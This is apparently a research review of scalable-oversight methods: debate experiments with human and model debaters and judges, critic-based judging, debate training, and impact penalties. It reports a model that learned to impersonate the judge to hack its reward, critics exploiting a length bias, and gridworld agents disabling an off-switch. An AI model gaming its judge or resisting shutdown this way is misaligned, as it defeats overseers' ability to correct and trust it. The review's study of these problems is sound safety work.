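*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of how well models understand long documents. It consists of multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. People who had read the whole text wrote the questions. Others answered them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Those with 45 seconds could answer only about half of the questions. Human accuracy was 93.5%, while the models tested reached 55.4%.

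To turn a question about a story into a debate, researchers keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. In the later experiments, they also chose questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had missed, so the answer was clear but hard to find. Two debaters read the story and defend one answer each. The judge sees only what they write, including short quotations that software checks word for word against the story. The stories are mostly old science fiction, which judges are unlikely to know. In 91% of debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

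One question asked why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater said that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the other that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The second debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favored disturbances near the United States, and the judge leaned 70% towards that answer. The first debater then quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car for the police to find. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it, and ended 99% confident in the scapegoat answer, which was correct. In a consultancy on the same question, a single adviser defended the wrong answer, and the judge did not find the right one.

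Hiding the text gives the debaters information the judge lacks, as the pixel game did in 2018, and it also solved some practical problems with language models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, explained that models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer to a factual question. If one side concedes, the judge's high accuracy is not evidence that debate works. The models conceded less often when debating a long story, because it nearly always contains some lines that seem to support the wrong answer. Hiding the story also makes the judge rely on the debate, which a judge who knows the subject could ignore.

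The design depends on the quotation checker, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different plot. The checker helps only if the judge takes its results into account. With the first set of instructions, Khan and colleagues' model judges gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones.

### Freelance writers and hurried judges

The first two experiments did not completely hide the story from the judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one.

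The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to read the arguments and search the story. Three of them judged each of roughly 1,500 questions. Judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (68% to 72%). Each range covers the different ways Parrish and colleagues had picked the wrong answer.

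One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), much the same team hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also picked the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges with the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals. Judges could abstain, and when bonuses gave them more reason to do so, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

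Poor writing does not seem to explain this result. Team members graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals; each type averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though they thought it might still help with highly technical tasks.

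### Competitive debaters

Michael and colleagues kept the questions but changed much else. Most of their debaters had competitive debating experience, the judge could see only quotations from the source text, and each debate continued until the judge ended it. Judges could question the debaters between rounds, but they lost a small part of their score for each extra round, which gave them a reason to stop once they were no longer learning much.

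Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Most of the difference came from dishonest advisers, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. When a judge asked for evidence against the adviser's answer, the adviser could say there was none. In a debate, the opponent would have supplied that evidence.

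The result is encouraging but not very strong. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or almost 5% after allowing for differences between judges. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, four months after the debates began, so the participants and their level of practice differed somewhat between the two groups of sessions.

The same study also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as a debater before human judges. Debate had no advantage over consultancy in this test, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one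 (74%).

### Language models on both sides

Khan and colleagues got better debates from models a few months later. Their main debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote about 100 words at the same time. Each debater wrote at least 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. The instructions also gave the debaters private space for planning and told them to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the attack in the third.

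In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test with no help, they were right 60% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. The last figure is close to chance, so the model probably did not remember the stories from its training.

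The model judge's 22-point gap exaggerates the value of debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports that this judge accepted the answer of a lone adviser about 90% of the time, and a judge that always accepts the adviser's answer is right half the time, whatever the adviser says. With human judges, the gap was 10 points, the same as in the all-human experiment.

Khan and colleagues also tested the claim on which debate depends, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They entered 20 versions of four models in a tournament and rated how persuasive each was. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and the advantage was larger for the better debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, however, the judge made more mistakes when the adviser was more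 persuasive. This is good evidence for the claim on these stories, but developers had trained all the models to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying than at telling the truth.

Some of the improvement between Michael and colleagues' debate experiment and Khan and colleagues' probably came from learning how to instruct the models, rather than from replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Turbo. In their first trial with human judges, in November 2023, Khan and colleagues used the same 32,000-token version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without choosing among drafts, and debate still beat consultancy. The questions and judges were different, so the comparison is rough. Michael and colleagues had also suspected that they had not worked thoroughly enough on how to instruct their models.

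In 2021 the stories were much longer than most language models could read at once, so a model could hardly have debated them in full.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Choosing among drafts does not change the model, so Khan and colleagues' results did not test debate as a training method. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reported an early attempt by Anthropic to train debaters. Each debater gave one long argument, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did not count this increase as significant and described their own as the first significant one.

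They used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, a small model whose weights Meta had released for anyone to download. Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected and the GPT-4 debates of Khan and colleagues. It then debated copies of itself:

1. At some point in a debate, the model writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
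2. Each version of the debate continues to the end, and the judge says how confident it is in that side.
3. Training makes the speech with the higher score more likely, by an amount that depends on how far apart the scores are.

The debating model does not need to be told which answer is right. Arnesen and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the original model agreed with a lone adviser too often, 72% of the time.

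Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training advisers to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The improvement is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it came from the kind of training suggested in the 2018 proposal.

Another comparison used "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two advisers side by side, one for each answer, who never see each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides, and less from rebuttal, which was supposed to be the point of debate. But more persuasive advisers did not make the judge more accurate in double consultancy either, so debate may still have an advantage as models improve.

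The table lists the experiments in order, with what changed each time.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Judge's access to the story | What changed | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | Starting point | 68–72% with arguments, 72–74% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes | Rebuttals, more time | 72% with arguments, 75% with quotations only |
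| Michael and colleagues, people | Mostly competitive debaters | The same group of people | Quotations only | Hidden story, debating skill, length, judge's questions | 84% debate, 74% consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | Model as debater | 78% debate, 80% consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 21 people | Quotations only | Better model debaters | 88% debate, 78% consultancy |
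| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | Model as judge | 76% debate, 54% consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, trained by self-play | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Quotations only | Training | 4 points higher after training |

### Why debate helped in 2023 and not in 2022

Competitive debaters succeeded where freelance writers had failed, with no language model as debater or judge. Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, so the debaters' ability, though the natural explanation, may not be the only one. They also pointed to longer debates, questions from the judge and hiding the story from the judge as possible reasons.

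Debate length is probably not the main reason for the different results. Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. Arnesen and colleagues obtained their gain with two rounds. Length may matter more when people debate and judge, since a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the all-human experiment had ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

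Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since asking questions ought to let a judge direct the debate to whatever the judge is unsure about. Model judges did slightly worse when they asked questions.

None of these experiments changed only the judge's access to the story, so that access remains a serious candidate explanation for their different results. A judge with five minutes and the full text may learn more from searching it than from two debaters, one of whom is arguing for a wrong answer. Hiding the story also changes what counts as a benefit. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and some well-chosen quotations, while the later experiments tested whether two advocates are better than one for a judge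 who has neither. The same debaters could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

One of Khan and colleagues' side experiments suggests that this is part of the answer. GPT-4-Turbo judges became considerably more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, and less accurate when they saw only the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people in 2022, when quotations helped and arguments added nothing. In both cases the checked quotations seem to have provided most of the benefit, while the arguments gave the dishonest side room to mislead. The later experiments might also have reported a null result if they had compared debate with quotations alone.

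The evidence that debaters' skill matters is stronger when the judge cannot read the story. Human judges did worse when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker debaters, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. In 67% of the debates between the stronger models that people misjudged, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common cause of error. Because judges cannot search the story's several thousand words themselves, a debater who can find the decisive line is useful to them.

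These experiments needed a debater who could read the source text and a judge who could not, and people could fill both roles. This counts against the strict version of the first candidate condition, that experiments on debate had to wait for cheap language models. Irving and Askell had proposed using human debaters in 2019, and nearly all of the 2023 study's design would have been possible then. The study took its questions from a test built for language models, but a determined team could have written its own.

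Clear positive results from debate with the models of 2023 and 2024 seem harder to get without information asymmetry. Kenton and colleagues, among others, also tried tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem, and the results were more mixed.

### What a debate costs

Human debaters are slow and expensive. In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid a writer $18 per story plus an average bonus of $7.43 for about 14 arguments, or about $3.60 for one argument on each side. In the second experiment, writers earned $25.20 per story for about 12 rebuttals, or $4.20 for a pair. One written exchange with rebuttals therefore cost nearly $8 before anyone judged it, and it was that low only because each writer read a story once and then answered a dozen questions about it. A live debate would cost $30 if two debaters and a judge each spent half an hour on it at $20 an hour, roughly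 what the writers earned.

A model debate in Khan and colleagues' format cost an estimated 60 cents at OpenAI's list price for GPT-4-Turbo at the time, which was $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The debaters write six speeches, and the estimate assumes that for each one the model reads 9,000 tokens (a 7,000-token story, the instructions and the debate so far) and writes 400, including its private planning. A model judge that reads the debate twice, with the answers in a different order the second time, adds less than 10 cents.

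| One debate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Freelance writers, two turns, without a judge | $8 |
| Two debaters and a judge, half an hour each at $20 an hour | $30 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one draft per speech, with a model judge | $0.70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts, with a model judge | $6 |

The last row is surprisingly high because Khan and colleagues generated 48 drafts to get 16 of the right length, and the model then had to rate those 16. At early 2024 list prices, their best debates cost nearly as much as a written exchange between freelancers. They may have paid less, since they had help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs for academics.

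Speed was a bigger advantage of using models. The tournament had 40 matches, each covering 291 questions twice with the sides reversed the second time, for a total of 23,280 debates. Michael and colleagues took about seven months to collect 413 debates and consultancies with human writers. At that rate, the tournament would have taken more than thirty years. At $8 a debate, it would have cost about $186,000, if enough writers could be found. Even with models, Khan and colleagues stopped the tournament after four rounds instead of five, partly to save money.

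Replacing models with people is even harder when the debaters are being trained. A model that learns by self-play needs a verdict on each of a great many speeches and an opponent that improves as it does. People could write examples for it to imitate, as they did for Arnesen and colleagues, and judge some of the debates, but they could not realistically supply all the other speeches and verdicts. Cheap models were therefore probably necessary for training, though only convenient for a single test of debate.

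Prices were already falling during this work. Khan and colleagues began their trials with the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, which cost $60 per million tokens read and $120 per million written, and switched to GPT-4-Turbo six days later. By the estimate above, this cut the price of a simple debate from about $4 to 70 cents. Later in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues used a debater that anyone could download. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If debates followed the same trend, a 70-cent debate would cost less than half a cent two years later.

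Human judges have not become cheaper in the same way. Khan and colleagues paid theirs $35 an hour, and more than a thousand hours of judging produced 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes, or about $5.40, each. Paying the judges accounts for nearly the whole cost of such an experiment once the debaters cost almost nothing.

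## Debate experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

Some debate experiments show the judge the whole problem and rely on the debaters being more capable than the judge. They test whether debate helps a judge who can read everything and still cannot tell whether an answer is right, as may be the case for supervisors of advanced AI. This is a worse position than that of a judge who cannot read a story, since that judge would not need a debate if given the text. If early language models were not capable enough to create a gap between debaters and judge, hiding the text may have been only a temporary substitute for one.

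### Nine tasks and two baselines

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a large test on nine question sets, with each question turned into a choice between a right and a wrong answer. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the questions covered school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, general exam subjects and graduate-level science. The ninth set contained questions about images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

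On every type of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and his co-authors thought this was probably an easy test, because the adviser in consultancy had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is to compare debate with giving the judge no help, and those results were mixed. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least this large if debate made no difference.

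| Task | Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better |
| Hidden article | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Text, nothing hidden | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Text, nothing hidden | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Text, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Text, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |
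| Images, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves two informative judges for the text tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem, and only one of them clearly gained from debate. Later papers say either that debate beat consultancy in this study or that it failed to beat direct answering, and both descriptions are accurate.

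Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. A judge who heard only this model believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the model, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and right answers somewhat more often. This difference matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training.

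### A critic who can agree

Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported mostly negative results in February 2026. On programming and reasoning tasks, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers. Flawed scoring contributed to these results. One programming benchmark contained tests that failed correct programs, including a test that expected three files in one place to have the same name. The researchers reviewed the benchmark and found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. Bad tests hurt debate in particular, because a critic can truthfully say that a good program will fail the tests.

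In May they published a more successful design. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this procedure:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it.
3. The two exchange two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

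In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. Neither debate nor this baseline forces a model to defend an answer it believes is false, so the baseline is harder to beat than the usual form of consultancy.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

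Elasky and his co-authors scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Accuracy is 60%, although the judge has caught no mistakes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated for each kind of verdict, and it is low if either number is low. For "correct" verdicts, precision (the share of those verdicts that are right) is 60% and recall (the share of correct solutions that receive that verdict) is 100%, so F1 is 75%. For "incorrect" verdicts, F1 is zero because the judge gave none. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 37.5%.

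The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing of debater and judge. "Solved alone" is the share of problems that the debater and the judge each solved without help.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Visual logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
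| Visual logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for the first three pairings and made no clear difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing is probably closer to 7 points. The judge originally had instructions to treat the proposer's defense as biased, which made it reject too many correct programs in consultancy. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved by 8 points and debate by about 1.

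When Elasky and colleagues posted an update in June, one commenter worried that macro-F1 might favor debate simply because judges approve fewer answers when there is a critic. The team replied that, for the larger Qwen pairing, two judges guessing at random, one with the real judges' approval rate in debate and the other with their rate in consultancy, would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points for the three pairings that gained.

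### What the critic and the judge have to do

According to Elasky and his co-authors, debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarizing it.

Models are usually better at checking solutions than at finding them, but that isn't enough to meet the first requirement. It was true in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, so it had nothing useful to add.

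For the second requirement, the researchers reviewed the reasons judges gave for correct verdicts. Judges in the successful pairings did their own checks in 78% to 100% of these cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, so having a critic apparently made it less likely to check.

The best evidence for the first requirement is an experiment that changed only the judge. A judge as capable as the debaters read the existing transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing. Macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while in debate it barely changed. A judge that can find the mistakes alone gains less from a critic, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3. With the simpler instructions, that advantage was no longer statistically significant.

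The evidence for the second requirement is weaker. Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the comparison cannot show that each matters separately. In June, Elasky and colleagues conceded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may come from critics making mistakes on harder problems, but these judges were clearly not very independent of the critic.

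This limits what we can learn from the experiment about the 2018 proposal, in which the debaters compete to win. Here the critic was free to agree and was not trained to win, and the same commenter said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader". A judge who does well by copying an honest critic could do very badly with a dishonest one.

The rebuttals added almost nothing, as the table shows. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one and three turns. A second independent adviser did not help as the critic did, at least on the programming problems, where it made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 for the smaller one. So a single critique was the useful part of the procedure, at least when the models had no training in debate.

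The June update added mathematics problems, where the result again depends on the choice of baseline. Elasky and colleagues counted gpt-oss as a success in mathematics because debate scored 74.6 and consultancy 68.2. But the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so debate protected it from a misleading defense but did not improve on its score without one. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate did improve on the answer alone, from 64.1 to 69.0, and it also beat this baseline in the three earlier successes.

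### Experts who try to agree

If the judge is too weak to settle an argument, the expert models could try to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and other academic subjects. Two strong models answered independently, and the researchers kept only questions where the models disagreed and one was right. The models then had up to five turns to find the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and in each turn either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weak judge then read the exchange.

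Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after a debate in which neither expert could change position. They scored 57.0% when they read the two experts' separate arguments, and 19.6% with no help. Comparing debate with the last figure overstates its benefit, because a judge who hears two experts, one of whom is right, can get half the questions right by choosing between them at random.

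Cooperation therefore improved on debate, but the judge contributed little to the improvement. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always believing the better expert in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the whole procedure, but a supervisor would first have to know which expert was better.

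Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. This is a large assumption for a safety method, since two dishonest experts could agree on a false answer and leave the judge with no opposing argument. Cooperation's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. For one pair of experts, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges and lost by about 3 points with stronger ones.

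### Human judges and trained debaters

Two later studies tested parts of the original proposal that the experiments with critics had left out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges included people, and the debaters had to defend assigned positions. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One debate was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restrained an existing market or only funded early research. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with no hidden source to quote from.

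People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Human judges had reached 88% in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, where the judges could not see the story.

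The results for AI judges were less encouraging. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a larger gap between debater and judge is not always better. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Qwen3-4B in 2026 also did not benefit, which suggests that debate helps only when the judge needs help and is capable enough to use it.

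Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate for training. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw both the problem and the solution. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

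In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near this peak as training continued. This stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

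However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors think training by debate will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to make spurious objections.

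It is still unclear how much the critic has to learn. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by generating many solutions, critiques and replies and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but choosing better critiques had no measurable effect. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no improvement. Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions, partly because each one required about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, even with cheap models.

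### Whether hidden text was a substitute

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt by researchers at New York University to run debates without hidden text using earlier models. People who could not program had to choose which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for each answer. The researchers dropped the design after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. This problem, which the long stories had eased, came on top of the early models' lack of a large lead over the judge.

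Carro and colleagues kept the older format of assigned positions but used a much newer model, and their human judges improved. This suggests that better models removed at least part of the obstacle. The critic format removed another part because it didn't require anyone to defend a wrong answer. That format might have worked even in 2024, without hiding text from the judge. This is less likely because the two weakest pairings in the programming experiments used the critic format and gained nothing, but nobody seems to have tested it on the older models themselves.

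People could serve as debaters more capable than the judge well before machines could, as in Irving and Askell's trial debates on computer science and Barnes and Christiano's on physics. Debate experiments could therefore begin without hiding text from the judge, although those early ones did not clearly show that debate makes judges more accurate. Hiding text was probably necessary for the first clear successes, with people in 2023 and with models in 2024, but it is not necessary for debate in general.

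Debate seems to help only when the debaters have some advantage over the judge, either hidden information or greater ability. The evidence on ability is limited. The critic experiments on programming and logic covered five pairings, and in each the critic and judge came from the same company, so they may share blind spots. All the tasks had known answers, which researchers needed to score the judges. A developer can check a program by running tests and has little need for a debate about it. It is still unclear whether a critic helps a weaker judge assess something like a research plan, which has no such test.

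## Impact penalties and approval-based training, rebuilt for language models

Researchers could stage debates between language models with few changes to the rules, but impact penalties and approval-based training needed more work. The best-known impact penalty relied on values that an agent could calculate only in a fairly simple world, and approval-based training relied on an overseer's considered opinion of every action the agent might take. In both cases, people other than the original proposers found a substitute for these values or opinions that was easier to obtain.

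### The original penalty

In the penalty that Turner and colleagues tested in gridworlds in 2019, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals alongside the agent's real task. For each goal, Q(a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much these values change compared with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

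The agent maximises its task reward minus this penalty times a weight, and a larger weight makes it more cautious. Turner and his co-authors also divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals when it does nothing, so that the units of the goals would not matter.

The penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses, partly to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. An agent can achieve nothing after it is switched off, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly every goal. In a gridworld with an off-switch, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent penalised for both left it alone. The latter also passed the other four tests, such as not pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In one of the gridworlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough.

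All this depended on knowing the Q-values. The agent learned them by filling in a table over 6,000 practice episodes of at most 20 moves, and the full version also planned nine moves ahead with a perfect model of the board. But in a conversation, almost every state is new, and nobody has a perfect model of what the other person will write next.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended the penalty from tiny boards to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die around the agent. Learning random goals there would have taken far too much practice, so they trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number, and used that number as the reward for a single auxiliary goal. In the most unpredictable of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and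 caused 39% as many side effects. In another task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The method still needed an environment in which an agent could practise millions of times. Each agent trained for about five million steps, including a million spent learning the values for the auxiliary goal.

The penalty's weight was also hard to set. If it was too low, side effects returned. In the gridworlds, a weight above 1 stopped the agent from reaching its goal, because finishing the episode ended its ability to pursue anything else. In SafeLife, a high enough weight stopped the agent from moving at all. Designers had to find the usable range by trial and error, which is a poor method when an agent's errors do real damage.

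Turner included the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In a later online discussion of alignment ideas that researchers had abandoned, impact measures came first on the list.

### Scores from any evaluator

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the penalty and replaced the Q-values. Their method works as follows:

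1. The agent considers a few possible actions, including a cautious default, and gives each a utility.
2. Several overseers score each action. An overseer can be a small language model, a rule of thumb or anything else that returns a number.
3. The penalty for an action is the difference between its score and the default's score, added up over all overseers.
4. The system takes the action with the highest utility after subtracting the weighted penalty. The default wins ties.
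5. The system observes whether the action did harm, and raises or lowers the weight.

A language model can score an action it has never seen before. The method does not require working out what the agent could achieve later, so it does not need an environment for the agent to practise in.

Suppose the agent gives an action a utility of 1.0 and the default 0.6, and the penalty for the action is 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the action scores 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent chooses it. With a weight of 0.8, both score 0.6, and the agent breaks the tie in favor of the default. The weight needed to block the action is its utility advantage divided by its penalty, here 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the overseers had barely noticed anything wrong and the penalty were only 0.1, the weight would have to reach 4 before the agent chose the default.

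The designer chooses a target, such as violations on 10% of steps, rather than the weight itself. After each step, the weight changes by a fixed step size times the difference between the harm observed (0 or 1 in the simplest case) and the target. With a step size of 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01.

Suppose the choice in the example comes up repeatedly and the action always does harm. An agent that starts with a weight of zero takes the action nine times in a row, which raises the weight to 0.81, and then the agent chooses the default. It soon settles into taking the harmful action once every ten steps, which is the target rate. Because of the slow start, it commits 18 violations in the first hundred steps, within the maximum of 19 guaranteed by Overman and Bayati's theorem.

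The theorem works because the weight is a running count of violations beyond the allowance. The weight cannot rise much above the level at which the default is always chosen, so the excess stays limited and becomes a shrinking share of all steps. This is true even if an opponent chooses the situations. The theorem requires a default that never does harm and, in its basic form, someone who notices every violation immediately.

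As the example shows, the system limits how often a harmful action happens but never rules it out. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation would be unacceptable.

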